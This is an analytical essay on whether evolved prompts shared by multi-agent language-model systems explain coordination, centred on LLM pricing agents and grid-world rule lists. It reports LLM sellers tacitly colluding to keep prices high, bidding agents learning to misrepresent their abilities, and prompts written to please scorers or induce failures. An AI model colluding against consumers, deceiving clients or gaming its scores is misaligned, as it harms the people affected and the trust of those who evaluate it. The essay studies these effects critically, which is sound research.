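# Reading the evolved prompts of multi-agent language-model systems: can they reveal how the agents coordinate?

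## How a prompt shared by several agents is evolved

The simplest way to change what a large language model does is to change its instructions, or prompt. People usually write prompts by hand. In prompt optimisation, a second language model uses the results of past attempts to rewrite the prompt repeatedly and raise a score. The resulting text, perhaps a page long, is called an evolved prompt. Some researchers now evolve one prompt shared by several models that act at once, for instance in a simulated market. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, writes that this yields "explicit, human-interpretable representations of systematic coordination mechanisms". If that is right, anyone can learn how such a group of agents works together by reading its prompt.

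### Agents and their instructions

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. An agent is a model inside a program that stores information and supplies it to later calls. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent receives an observation, retrieves what is relevant from memory, reasons, plans, acts through an external tool and stores the outcome for next time. One of the simplest kinds of agent is a pricing agent, such as the one in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). In each period, the program sends the model its marginal cost, the prices and its own sales over the last 100 periods, and the plans it wrote in the previous period. The model returns new plans and a price. The program then calculates the sales, adds them to the history and starts the next period.

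The system prompt is the set of instructions that stays the same from call to call while the observations change. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, use the term broadly, for everything from safety rules to an agent's role and a project's conventions. They define a multi-agent system by its agents, a workflow that fixes whose output goes where, and a protocol for messages. Each agent consists of a system prompt and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. In a market simulation, the workflow and protocol are minimal. Two sellers set prices at the same time, and each learns the other's price afterwards. If they coordinate, they can do so only through their weights, their prompts, their own notes and the price history.

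### One turn of the GEPA loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced the method that serves as the example here. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) involves two roles. The acting agent does the task under the current prompt, and the optimiser revises the prompt. No weights change. The search runs like this:

1. The program keeps a pool of candidate prompts. At the start the pool holds a single seed prompt, which can be one line long.
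2. The program picks one candidate as the parent, and the acting agent works through a small batch of training tasks under it. The program records the reasoning, the tool calls, the answers and the scores, along with any comments that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message.
3. The optimiser receives the parent prompt and these records, with a request to work out which instructions led to success or failure. It then writes a revised prompt, the child. This is the reflection step.
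4. The acting agent repeats the same batch under the child. If the average score does not rise, the program discards the child.
5. A child that passes joins the pool, and the acting agent runs it on a separate validation set. The optimiser learns nothing from these runs, because their scores serve only to choose among candidates.
6. The program draws the next parent from the Pareto frontier and returns to step 2. When the budget runs out, the candidate with the best average on the validation set is the final prompt.

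Suppose the validation set has four tasks. Prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. The Pareto frontier contains A and B. It excludes C because A solves the same tasks as well as task 3, and it keeps B, despite its poor average, because no other prompt solves task 4. The program then draws a parent from the frontier at random, weighting each prompt by the number of tasks on which it is best, so A has a three in four chance and B has a one in four chance. This rule is meant to keep the search from endlessly revising a prompt that did well early on. With the model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues measured an average gain of 12.4 points with this rule and 6.1 points when the search always revised the current best prompt.

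The prompts grow quickly as they evolve. In a system that answers questions by searching documents twice, the seed prompt was a one-line instruction to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first document found. The evolved version had headings, a list of lessons, a warning against merely paraphrasing the question, and a worked example about the population of the Madeira archipelago.

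*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a search small enough to follow from start to finish. The task was competition mathematics, and the one-line seed prompt scored 0.859 in validation, on a scale that combines correctness with answer format and reliability. The first reflection added a rule to output only the final answer in a box and to prefer exact values to decimals (0.868). The second added a convention for multiple-choice answers and some reminders about particular areas of mathematics (0.919). The next two proposals failed the same-batch test. The last scored 0.912 and stayed in the pool because it did better on some tasks. On 250 fresh problems, the winning prompt raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. Much of that prompt, though, is about how to write an answer so that the scorer accepts it. An evolved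 prompt reflects what raised the score under a particular scoring rule, which may not be what a reader would call skill at the task.

The tests in the loop are also coarse. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a revision that fixes the errors in one small batch may break behaviour that was already correct elsewhere, and that a child can pass the same-batch test and still do worse than its parent on full validation. Each test scores the whole prompt, so if the optimiser adds six sentences and the score goes up, all six stay, including any that did nothing.

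### Knowledge in a prompt and knowledge in weights

The main alternative to prompt optimisation is reinforcement learning, which also runs a model on tasks and scores the results, but uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe this as a contrast between weight-based and prompt-based knowledge. Prompt optimisation leaves the model unchanged and produces a text, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model without producing a document that states what it learned.

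People can read an evolved prompt, delete a line from it, or give it to a different model. Agrawal and colleagues ran prompts evolved with Qwen3 8B unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini and found an average gain of 9 points across six benchmarks. That may be a favourable case, because *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) reports that an optimised prompt's advantage often fails to carry over to another benchmark or model.

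Prompt search also needs fewer model runs than reinforcement learning. GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and scored about 6 points higher on average with Qwen3 8B, though GRPO did clearly better on one mathematics test (38% against 32%). Using deliberately exploitable scoring rules, Biddulph and Carroll found that reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many calls to the acting model as prompt search, but in two of their three environments no prompt fully matched its results. Some of what a model can learn from a score apparently cannot be written into a prompt, or at least the optimisers failed to do so.

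An agent's behaviour also depends on what its model learned in training, because evolving the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Tian's sellers already priced above the competitive level before the optimiser had produced any text.

### What changes when all the agents share one prompt

Most work on teams of agents gives each agent its own prompt. This makes the search hard because the number of prompt combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. An instruction that suits one agent can also mislead the next agent in line, a problem that *MASPO* tries to repair. The optimisers that Bai and Shi tested revise one agent's prompt at a time, using feedback from the whole team's result and that agent's own records.

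A shared prompt does away with the combinations, because there is only one text to search over. Tian's market study works this way, and so, in a different setting, does the line of work in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which evolves lists of rules for agents in a grid world. Write M(r) for the shared prompt at round r, and D₁ to D_K for the K simulated markets in which the agents play. One round is then:

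Records(r) = Run(M(r); D₁, …, D_K)

M(r+1) = Revise(M(r), Records(r))

In Tian's experiment M(0) is the phrase "(no extra instruction)", placed in a slot beneath a fixed base prompt about maximising the user's profit. There are two sellers and four markets, so each round produces eight records. The optimiser takes them one after another, starting from m₀ = M(r) and rewriting the draft each time:

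mⱼ₊₁ = Optimiser(mⱼ, recordⱼ)

The eighth draft becomes M(r+1). Three rounds make 24 rewrites.

Each seller knows its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's prices. The optimiser of a shared prompt reads both sellers' records, so its draft can include lessons that neither seller could have drawn alone. Tian tries to prevent leaks by instructing the optimiser not to include specific prices or profit figures, or to use the prompt to pass on secrets.

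The optimiser's goal also changes to raising aggregate profit, so a trick that only moves customers from one seller to the other is worth little. Every edit reaches both sellers, so a new line about undercutting changes the behaviour of both a seller and its rival. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) similarly points out that when one agent reuses a single prompt over many rounds, there are fewer texts to optimise, but each has more influence on the outcome. When two sellers share a prompt, profit could rise because the advice to each is better or simply because both now follow the same advice.

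Tian's loop also lacks GEPA's safeguards. It has no pool, same-batch test or choice among candidates, so the last draft becomes the final prompt even if it did no better than the one before.

### Two prices to measure against

To tell whether sellers coordinate, economists compare their prices with two reference points. The market of Fish and colleagues gives convenient numbers. Two sellers offer similar products, each unit costs 1 to make, and buyers can also buy nothing. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

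q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The second seller's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped.

The Nash equilibrium price is the one at which neither seller can earn more by changing its own price while the other's stays put. Here it is about 1.47. The joint monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge to maximise the total profit, and here it is about 1.92. Putting these prices into the formula gives:

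| Prices | Units sold | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 47 each | 22 each |
| Both charge 1.92 | 37 each | 34 each |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | 62 and 22 | 41 and 20 |

Both sellers are better off at 1.92 than at 1.47. But if the rival stays at 1.92, a seller can cut its price to 1.66 and earn 41 instead of 34, at the rival's expense. In a single period, this incentive to undercut drives prices back down towards 1.47. Any price above the Nash level is called supracompetitive, and keeping prices there without an agreement or any messages is called tacit collusion. The coordination mechanism is whatever keeps the sellers from undercutting each other, perhaps the expectation that the rival will respond with a price cut of its own. Readers of the evolved prompt hope to find this mechanism in it.

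Tian uses a market model of the same family, in which buyers' sensitivity to price drifts over the run, so the two reference prices differ from market to market and over time. The sellers never learn either price, and calculating them requires market parameters that only the experimenter has.

### Readable, but an explanation?

Prompt optimisation does not always improve results. Gao, Wang and colleagues (*p1*, 2026) found that it works when the differences between prompts' true average scores are large enough compared with the random variation among answers to the same prompt. Accordingly, GEPA helped on a test of following precise instructions but not on competition mathematics. In teams, Bai and Shi measured effects from a gain of 24 percentage points to a loss of 16. On two benchmarks, the average effect fell from +2.4 points with two agents to −2.1 with ten.

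Even when the score changes, it doesn't show why. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would make a model fail without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt kept the original request and the required answer format, and added some trivia, including the fact that honey never spoils. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. Every sentence of the prompt is in plain English, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted the failure by reading it.

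A prompt full of sensible pricing advice looks nothing like that one. Even so, the advice may not explain why prices stayed high among the agents that received it.

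## Two evolved prompts and the rules their authors found in them

Two studies from early 2026 argue that a reader can learn how agents coordinate from their evolved prompt. Tian evolved pricing advice for two competing sellers. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues evolved a list of seven rules, which they call a constitution, for six agents gathering resources on a grid. The evidence that the text had any effect is much stronger for the constitution than for the pricing advice.

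### Two sellers and a page of pricing advice

Tian's sellers compete in a market with nested logit demand. This model extends the sales formula from the previous section by sorting products into groups, so that buyers switch more easily within a group than between groups. Buyers weigh a product's quality against p/α, where p is the price and α sets how much a given price puts them off. Because α drifts during the run, a price that did well in period 5 may do badly in period 25.

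OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played both sellers and served as the optimiser for the three rounds of revision. Tian held out four markets for testing, with different demand parameters from the four training markets, and each market ran for 30 periods. Tian banned specific numbers and secrets, restricted the optimiser to ASCII characters (plain letters, digits and punctuation), and gave it "higher prices than competitors" and "gradual price adjustments" as examples of suitable advice. So the optimiser had to write general advice whatever it found, and it had a hint about relative prices before it saw any sales records.

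Before the first revision, the sellers' high prices were unstable, and the collusion showed only in their combined results. With the evolved prompt, prices were steadier and the two profits more balanced. The distance between each seller's profit and the profit it would earn under monopoly pricing changed in Tian's experiment, but total profit did not change significantly in any round. Such a lack of improvement is common in prompt optimisation. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) reports that the target score failed to rise on test data in 17 of 54 runs.

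In the example market from the previous section, this distance can fall while total profit stays the same. If one seller charges 1.66 and the other 1.92, they earn 41 and 20. If both charge 1.70, they earn about 30 each. The total is 61 either way. At the monopoly price each would earn 34, and the average distance from 34 is about 10 in the first case and less than 4 in the second. So the measure can improve simply because the sellers split the same profit more evenly. Tian reasonably calls this better coordination, but it is a weaker result than an increase in the sellers' total profit.

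The distance was lower at round 3 than at round 0 (p = 0.0303, two-sample t-test). If the prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because three later rounds could be compared with round 0 on two measures. Multiplying p by three to correct for the three rounds alone gives 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. There were also only four markets, and the two sellers in each were reacting to each other, so there is less independent data than there appears to be.

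A bigger limitation is that the three rounds form a single chain of rewrites, so the experiment produced only one evolved prompt. A second chain might have produced different advice, with a different effect or no effect. Tian reports that the sellers also kept prices high and steady in the four test markets, but gives no figures. High prices there would prove little on their own, since sellers without the advice had also charged high prices.

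### What each round added

Round 1 filled the empty slot with advice about relative prices. A seller should watch the gap between its own price and its competitors' prices, because the best absolute price changes with the market. It should try prices on either side of a promising one, confirm the result and then stay there. If sales suddenly collapse, it has reached a "cliff" and should go back.

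Round 2 added a rule, called a ratchet in the prompt, that the seller should raise its price when competitors' prices drift upward, keeping the same relative discount or premium. It also added a rule that the seller should wait for at least two observations before deciding that it has found a cliff or a new best price, because one bad period may be noise.

Round 3 gave the seller three possible positions: VALUE (below the competitors' median price), IN-PACK (near it) and PREMIUM (near or above the highest). It recommended VALUE as the usual choice. It also added rules to avoid ties, avoid being the most expensive, keep experiments short, mark some prices as off-limits and stop experimenting towards the end of the run.

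Tian describes three elements as tacit coordination. Stable relative discounts let the two prices move in parallel, tie avoidance reduces conflict, and shared cliff detection gives both sellers "common knowledge about market boundaries".

The stable discount is the most convincing of these. If each seller follows the other's increases, prices can climb without either proposing it. But a seller that keeps a constant gap also follows its rival down. That might deter price cuts or start a price war, and the printed passages don't show which. They contain no threat to punish a rival for cutting its price.

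The cliffs are more puzzling, because the market has none. Under nested logit demand, sales can fall steeply as price rises, but they always change smoothly, even where two prices are equal, so "detection" is the wrong word. The optimiser probably inferred cliffs from sales that had dropped because α had drifted or the rival had changed its price. Two sellers might still coordinate by staying away from the same imaginary cliff.

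Much of the vocabulary also seems meant for a market with more sellers. The prompt refers to the minimum, median and maximum of the competitors' prices, but each seller has only one competitor, so the three are the same number. The prompt also advises sellers to avoid ties and avoid being the highest, but two sellers cannot both do this, because one must be more expensive unless they tie. Taken literally, the advice would have each seller try to price below the other, and simulating the rules is one way to find out what prices would result.

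This analysis is hard to extend because Tian's appendix prints only part of each prompt and replaces the rest with summaries in square brackets. It quotes the ratchet directly but only summarizes the rule about ties, so nobody outside the project can check that rule's wording or any exceptions to it. The omission is awkward because the paper promotes its prompt as one that people can read.

### Seven rules for six agents

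In the grid world of Kumar, Saito and colleagues, six agents live on a 6×6 board for 40 turns. Three of them need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 of stone and 30 of gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the 3×3 tiles around it. On each turn it takes one action: move, gather, deposit, give something away, send a message, rest, steal (which works 40% of the time) or attack (which kills the target 25% of the time). Every tenth turn, a part of the program called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two agents are left after turn 40.

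The researchers measure the outcome with a stability score:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. V is the share of agents still alive, and C is the amount of stealing and attacking, scaled between 0 and 1. Since V cannot exceed 2/6, the highest possible score is 0.6.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played the agents and rewrote the constitution. The search began with a constitution of sabotage and hoarding. It ran three populations of ten constitutions side by side, and every five iterations the best fifth of each population moved to the next one. The program scored every new constitution on two simulation runs. After 30 iterations, the constitution with the highest score had these seven rules, in order of priority:

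1. *Deposit First.* If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately. Do not move or gather on that turn.
2. *Survival Focus.* Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. *Gather & Deposit.* If you are not carrying a needed resource and are standing on one, gather it.
4. *Dynamic Targeting.* Move towards the resource your team is furthest short of. If a teammate is heading for the same tile, choose one next to it.
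5. *Share Resources.* Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. *Report Rich Cluster.* Broadcast a location only if it has at least two needed resources.
7. *Conflict Avoidance.* Do not attack or steal unless someone attacks you in the same turn.

The researchers compared the evolved constitution with three that had not gone through the search. Zero-Sum was the search's starting point. HHH instructs agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, based on the principles of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third from a description of the game. The researchers tested each constitution in ten runs.

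| Constitution | Stability score | Productivity | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| HHH | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The Overseer left two survivors under every constitution except Zero-Sum, whose agents killed one another. Survival therefore adds the same 0.1 to the other three scores, which differ almost entirely because of productivity. That difference is large, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.05 for HHH, 0.03 for Claude's constitution and 0.008 for the evolved one.

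Some of the scores are inconsistent. The ten runs of the evolved constitution include the two from the search that selected it. Those two averaged 0.577, but the highest score listed for any of the ten is 0.570. The discrepancy hardly matters, because even if the search runs did average 0.577, the eight new runs must have averaged about 0.55.

The paper's productivity figure of 91% is harder to explain. With an elimination every ten turns, the six agents have 180 turns between them (60 + 50 + 40 + 30). According to the paper, an agent gathers one unit per turn, so even if nobody moved or deposited, they could collect only 180 of the 300 units that the two projects need, or 60%. Something in the published description must be wrong or missing, although the comparison of the four constitutions can still be valid if they all ran in the same program.

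The researchers attribute the result to predictability. When every agent follows the same rules in the same order, an agent that sees a teammate carrying wood can expect it to deposit the wood next, without any announcement. In one excerpt from the HHH runs, an agent holding wood reasons that honesty requires it to share information, and it uses its turn to broadcast. One full run under the evolved constitution contains only three broadcasts, all about the same pile of stone.

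A simpler explanation is that sending a message uses up a turn, so an agent that stops broadcasting has more turns for gathering, whether or not its teammates can predict what it will do. The search history also suggests that silence mattered less than the final comparison implies. At iteration 18, a constitution scored 0.517 with 83% productivity while its agents still used a quarter of their actions for messages and gifts. The winning constitution appeared at iteration 23, when "Deposit First" was introduced. Messages and gifts fell to 0.4% of actions and productivity rose to 95%, a much smaller step than the one from HHH to either constitution.

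The researchers also report discovering that specific, strictly ordered rules beat vague principles. But the optimiser's instructions included questions about whether the rules were specific enough, whether their priority order was optimal and whether agents were wasting turns. The evolved constitution is specific, ordered and sparing with turns. The search may well have confirmed that these properties are good in this game, but the instructions had already suggested them.

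### Other groups with evolved strategy texts

In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed up the first study by giving each of two opposing factions its own constitution. In one grid-world experiment, they scored the Red faction only on how badly the Blue faction did, and started it with five purely hostile rules. Over 30 generations Red's list grew to eight or nine rules, including productive ones that the starting text had ruled out and the score did not reward. Red's performance fell from 0.87 at generation 5 to 0.51 at the end, but the decline disappeared when the researchers tested each candidate on five runs instead of two. With so few runs, lines can apparently get into a constitution because the optimiser tends to write them, even if they do no good, which is a reason to read evolved rules with caution. The first study also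 used two runs per candidate.

Competition can lead agents to develop deceptive strategies. In the bidding game of *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents with private information about their own abilities compete for a client's contract and revise their strategies as they go. They learned to misrepresent those abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Each agent develops its own text, so a reader would have to compare the two prompts to see how the agents interact.

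In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents with different system prompts solved arithmetic problems. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts took their place. When the market charged for every token (roughly, a word or part of one) that an agent produced, the surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The market had no penalty for mistakes, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Such lines make it obvious that the agents will say little, but a reader has to work out that more wrong answers will be a side effect.

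Other researchers turn the strategies into code. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked a model to write a strategy in plain language, had the same model translate it into a program, and let successful strategies spread by imitation. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) describes an earlier version in which models could criticise and rewrite their strategies before GPT-4o converted them into Python functions. Because the program makes every move, there is much less doubt about whether the agents follow the written strategy, but the translation into code could still be inaccurate.

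Two recent multi-agent systems put their coordination instructions in a separate text. *CEPO* (2026) separates a coordinator prompt, which all agents share, from an executor prompt for each agent, and optimises the two kinds with different guidance. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a meta-optimiser revises the roles, coordination protocol and knowledge management of a team of coding agents. Separating the coordination text makes it easier to find, but doesn't guarantee that it coordinates the team.

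### Four premises

Neither Tian nor Kumar, Saito and colleagues spell out how they get from the words of a prompt to the mechanism behind the agents' behaviour. The inference needs four premises:

1. **The prompt made the difference.** The agents did better because of the evolved text, and not because of chance or something else that changed at the same time.
2. **The agents take its words as a reader does.** When a pricing prompt recommends a "clear but not extreme discount", the model understands roughly what a person would.
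3. **The agents act on its written rules and on little else.** Their training, the base prompt and their own notes do not account for most of what they do.
4. **Holding these rules in common is what coordinates them.** The agents' choices fit together because everyone has the same text, and would not fit as well if each had different but equally good advice.

A prompt can be useful without meeting all of these conditions. It cannot explain the coordination unless it does.

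### Did the prompt make the difference?

Instructions can change how groups of agents behave. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small differences in a prompt can substantially change how far prices rise above the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the Nash level and almost down to cost. To tell whether the evolved prompts made a difference in this section's two experiments, we need to know what else stayed the same.

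In Tian's study, the model, the base prompt, the training markets, the number of periods and the information available to each seller were the same in every round. Only the text in the slot changed, so if the steadier prices were not due to chance, the text caused them.

Luck may explain the result, because language models give different answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) evaluated an identical prompt twice on 30 competition problems, and 4 were solved in one evaluation and 3 in the other. Tian does not report running the sellers a second time with the empty prompt to see how much the distance to monopoly profit varies when the prompt stays the same.

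Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with the lines that Tian singles out. The base prompt, which stays in place throughout, tells sellers to try a wide range of prices and calls this exploration critical. A seller that obeys it will have erratic prices. The evolved prompt tells the seller to stop probing and stay with what works, which should make prices steadier in any market, even one with no rival to coordinate with. A useful comparison would have been a single sentence in the same slot with just that instruction.

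Another missing control is rewriting without selection, which Pilgrim and colleagues did include. In their accuracy market, where wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. The control had no money, and the program replaced randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%. This was about half the gain in the accuracy market, though with ten runs it was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the rewriting, seems to add instructions to work carefully whether or not anything rewards them.

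The equivalent for Tian would be to have GPT-5.2 rewrite the pricing prompt 24 times without showing it any sales records. If prices became just as steady, the prompt's text would still have caused the change, but it would reflect GPT-5.2's general assumptions about pricing rather than what the sellers had learned.

The case for the constitution is much stronger. The agents' model, the grid, the available actions and the eliminations were the same for all four constitutions, and the scores are far apart. Luck in the search cannot explain the winner's score, because it averaged about 0.55 in eight fresh runs, while Claude's constitution averaged 0.332. The fresh runs matter because the winner of a long search may owe its original score to luck, and the researchers estimate about 180 simulations per search, or about 90 constitutions at two runs each. Marchenko and Somov (2026) report an example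 in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*. On a test of toxic-comment detection, the best of 36 prompts improved accuracy for the worst-served group by 1.9 percentage points, but the luckiest prompt would have gained 2.7 points on average even if none had been better than the original.

But the comparison does not show that evolution was necessary. Claude had one attempt, while evolution had about 90. The paper's abstract describes Claude as knowing the objective, but the printed request explains the game without giving the scoring formula. The request also states that agents can carry one resource at a time, whereas the simulation's specification gives them unlimited capacity. Claude might have written something like "Deposit First" if it had been given a few tries and shown the scores.

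The constitution may also fit its environment too closely. The configuration sets a fixed random seed, so the tests may have used the same map as the search. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* reports how much such overlap can inflate a result in a different setting. Optimisation raised accuracy on 64 legal questions from 69% to 73% when the optimiser had not seen them, and to 95% when it had. Tian handled this better by setting aside separate test markets. A follow-up by Kumar and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They gave the same constitution to three agents on an 8×8 grid with a hostile faction, and the agents stayed ahead of the faction for all 30 generations, though the rules and scoring had changed too much to compare the scores with the earlier ones.

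In each study, these results come from a single model. Marchenko and Somov took four optimised prompts that had significantly helped the worst-served group with Gemma 3 12B and ran them unchanged on two other models of similar accuracy. None of the gains carried over to either model, and two of the prompts did significant harm. Tian does not report trying the prompts on a second model, and neither do Kumar, Saito and colleagues.

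## Ways of extracting rules from a strategy prompt

Testing whether agents act on their prompt's rules requires a list of those rules. The grid-world constitution of Kumar, Saito and colleagues is already a numbered list. But Tian's pricing prompt is loose prose about bands, cliffs, anchors and stances, and two careful readers could easily extract different rules from it. Researchers have about half a dozen ways of turning such prose into rules, most developed for single prompts or for agents' notes.

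### Comparing successive versions

The easiest method is to put two versions of a prompt side by side and list the additions, deletions and changes of wording. Tian does this by marking material from rounds 1, 2 and 3 in blue, red and green, and "emergent coordination mechanisms" in violet. The first three colours record facts about the text, but violet records Tian's judgement of what the text does, which comparing the wording cannot confirm.

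Comparing versions can still reveal what a reader of the final prompt would miss. In round 2, the prompt advised a seller whose profit grew with each small price increase to "keep climbing" until there was clear evidence of a peak or a cliff. By round 3, it advised the seller to stop probing upward after a couple of weak results. The ratchet, the rule about following competitors' prices upward, appears in the printed part of round 2 but not in the printed part of round 3. Tian's summary of round 3 mentions a "DISCOUNT-TO-LEADER" tracker, so something similar may have survived, but it is unclear whether the ratchet itself was still in the final prompt. Eight rewrites separate each printed version from the next, so the comparison shows only the net change.

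A list of edits also doesn't give the reasons for them, and guessing those reasons can go badly wrong. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, starting from GEPA's official seed prompt. The seed was defective because it put the field for the final answer before the field for the working, so the model had to answer before working anything out. Qwen3 4B scored 23.81% with this seed and 85.59% after the researchers swapped the two fields by hand.

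GEPA lowered accuracy to 13.50%. Over successive versions of the prompt, it added instructions to work step by step, verify each calculation and break the problem into parts, but it left the fields in the wrong order. Anyone reading those edits would conclude that the model was careless at arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues sorted the optimiser's diagnoses into categories, none concerned the order of the fields, whether Qwen3 8B or GPT-4o mini rewrote the prompt.

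The VISTA paper calls the missing reasons "trajectory opacity", and its method is meant to supply them. One model proposes several hypotheses about what is going wrong and labels each with a category. A second model rewrites the prompt separately for each hypothesis, and the program tests the rewrites on the same small batch. The best rewrite can join the pool along with its label and its gain in accuracy, so the history becomes a tree with a stated reason on every branch. From the same defective seed, VISTA reached 87.57%.

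Most of that improvement came from a list of common faults that the researchers had prepared. When the model had to think of its own hypotheses, accuracy was only 22.97%, so labelling the edits was not enough to uncover the cause. A label can also be wrong even when the score rises, because the rewrite may have changed something else.

### Tracing an edit to its records

Another way to find the reason for a rule is to look at the optimiser's input for the rewrite that added it. Tian's loop suits this method well because each of the 24 rewrites used the record of one seller in one market. A reader with the intermediate drafts could check whether the advice about cliffs first appeared after a seller's sales had collapsed, but the paper prints only the text from the end of each round.

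Even a perfect match between a rule and a record could be a coincidence, because optimisers sometimes write much the same advice whatever records they are given. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* by giving GPT-4 fake mistakes. They flipped the acting model's recorded answers on every training example and drew the "errors" from the altered records. Optimisation worked about as well as with real errors on three of four tasks, and only slightly worse on the fourth.

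In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) obtained a related result with Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model than GPT-4. They compared nine versions of the reflection step, including one in which the optimiser saw only the current prompt and a description of the task. This version ranked best at improving on the parent prompt, but its final prompts gained only 1.4 percentage points on test data, compared with 8.0 points when the optimiser read the parent prompt's failures.

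The blind edits had also skipped the small-batch test, so that result may not show that the records matter. When blind edits had to pass the test, they gained about 4.5 points, slightly more than the roughly 3.7 points from edits based on an ordinary mix of successes and failures. With one search per dataset, this difference means little. An experiment would give better evidence that a rule came from a record if the optimiser stopped writing the rule when it read a different record.

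Some newer optimisers build the connection in from the start. The program in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) groups failures that share an attribute, adds successes from the same region of the task, and requests an edit aimed at the difference between them. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) presents a tool for writing filters for online comments. The tool divides a prompt into a description and separate criteria, and steers each edit towards the criterion most closely related to the user's feedback. In an experiment with 16 social media users, participants found these revisions easier to interpret than free-form ones, and the filters performed about as well. A strategy prompt for several agents could have the same structure.

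### Human readers and model readers

Social scientists often extract categories from text by coding. Two or more people work through it independently with a codebook, which defines the categories, and label every sentence. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sentences on which the readers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Suppose a prompt has 50 sentences, and each reader marks 10 as rules about responding to a rival, with 8 of them in common. The readers agree on 46 of the 50 sentences, or 92%. They would agree on 68% by chance, so kappa is 0.24/0.32 = 0.75.

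Kappa tends to be high when readers know exactly what to look for. Biddulph and Carroll report 0.85 between two people checking for known exploits of a scoring rule, and 0.76 between those people and language-model judges. Readers of the pricing prompt have a harder job because its statement that the VALUE position is usually the "profit workhorse" might be an instruction or just an observation, which would have to be settled in a codebook before they start.

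Readers can also agree and be wrong. Two economists could agree that the cliff rule gives both sellers knowledge of the market's boundaries, but they would be mistaken because this market has no cliffs. Tian does not report a second reader for the passages marked in violet.

A language model can do the same job in seconds if given the prompt and asked to list every condition and action. This makes it practical to code every draft of a long search. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way to group similar complaints in an optimiser's feedback, and found that the same complaints recurred from step to step.

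The model may supply a missing condition or smooth over a contradiction, making the list of rules look more complete and consistent than the prompt is. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a model investigate odd behaviour in other models, running 5 to 15 experiments on each case before writing an explanation. The researchers still expected many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and used only the experimental results for scoring. A model that has only read a prompt has much less evidence. It may also reason in the same way as the optimiser, particularly if both are GPT-5.2.

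### Grouping sentences by embedding

When there are thousands of sentences, researchers can use a program to find the themes. Fish and colleagues did this for the 88,419 sentences in their sellers' plans. An embedding model converted each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, reduced each list to 20 numbers. The k-means algorithm then divided the sentences into 20 clusters, and a language model wrote a four-word summary of what the sentences in each cluster were doing.

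The analyst's choices affect the map. *EconEvals* (2025) applied the technique to notes from another pricing experiment, but grouped 70,231 whole paragraphs instead of sentences and used 80 clusters instead of 20. Since some models wrote far more than others, it repeated the analysis with an equal number of paragraphs from each model and got much the same clusters.

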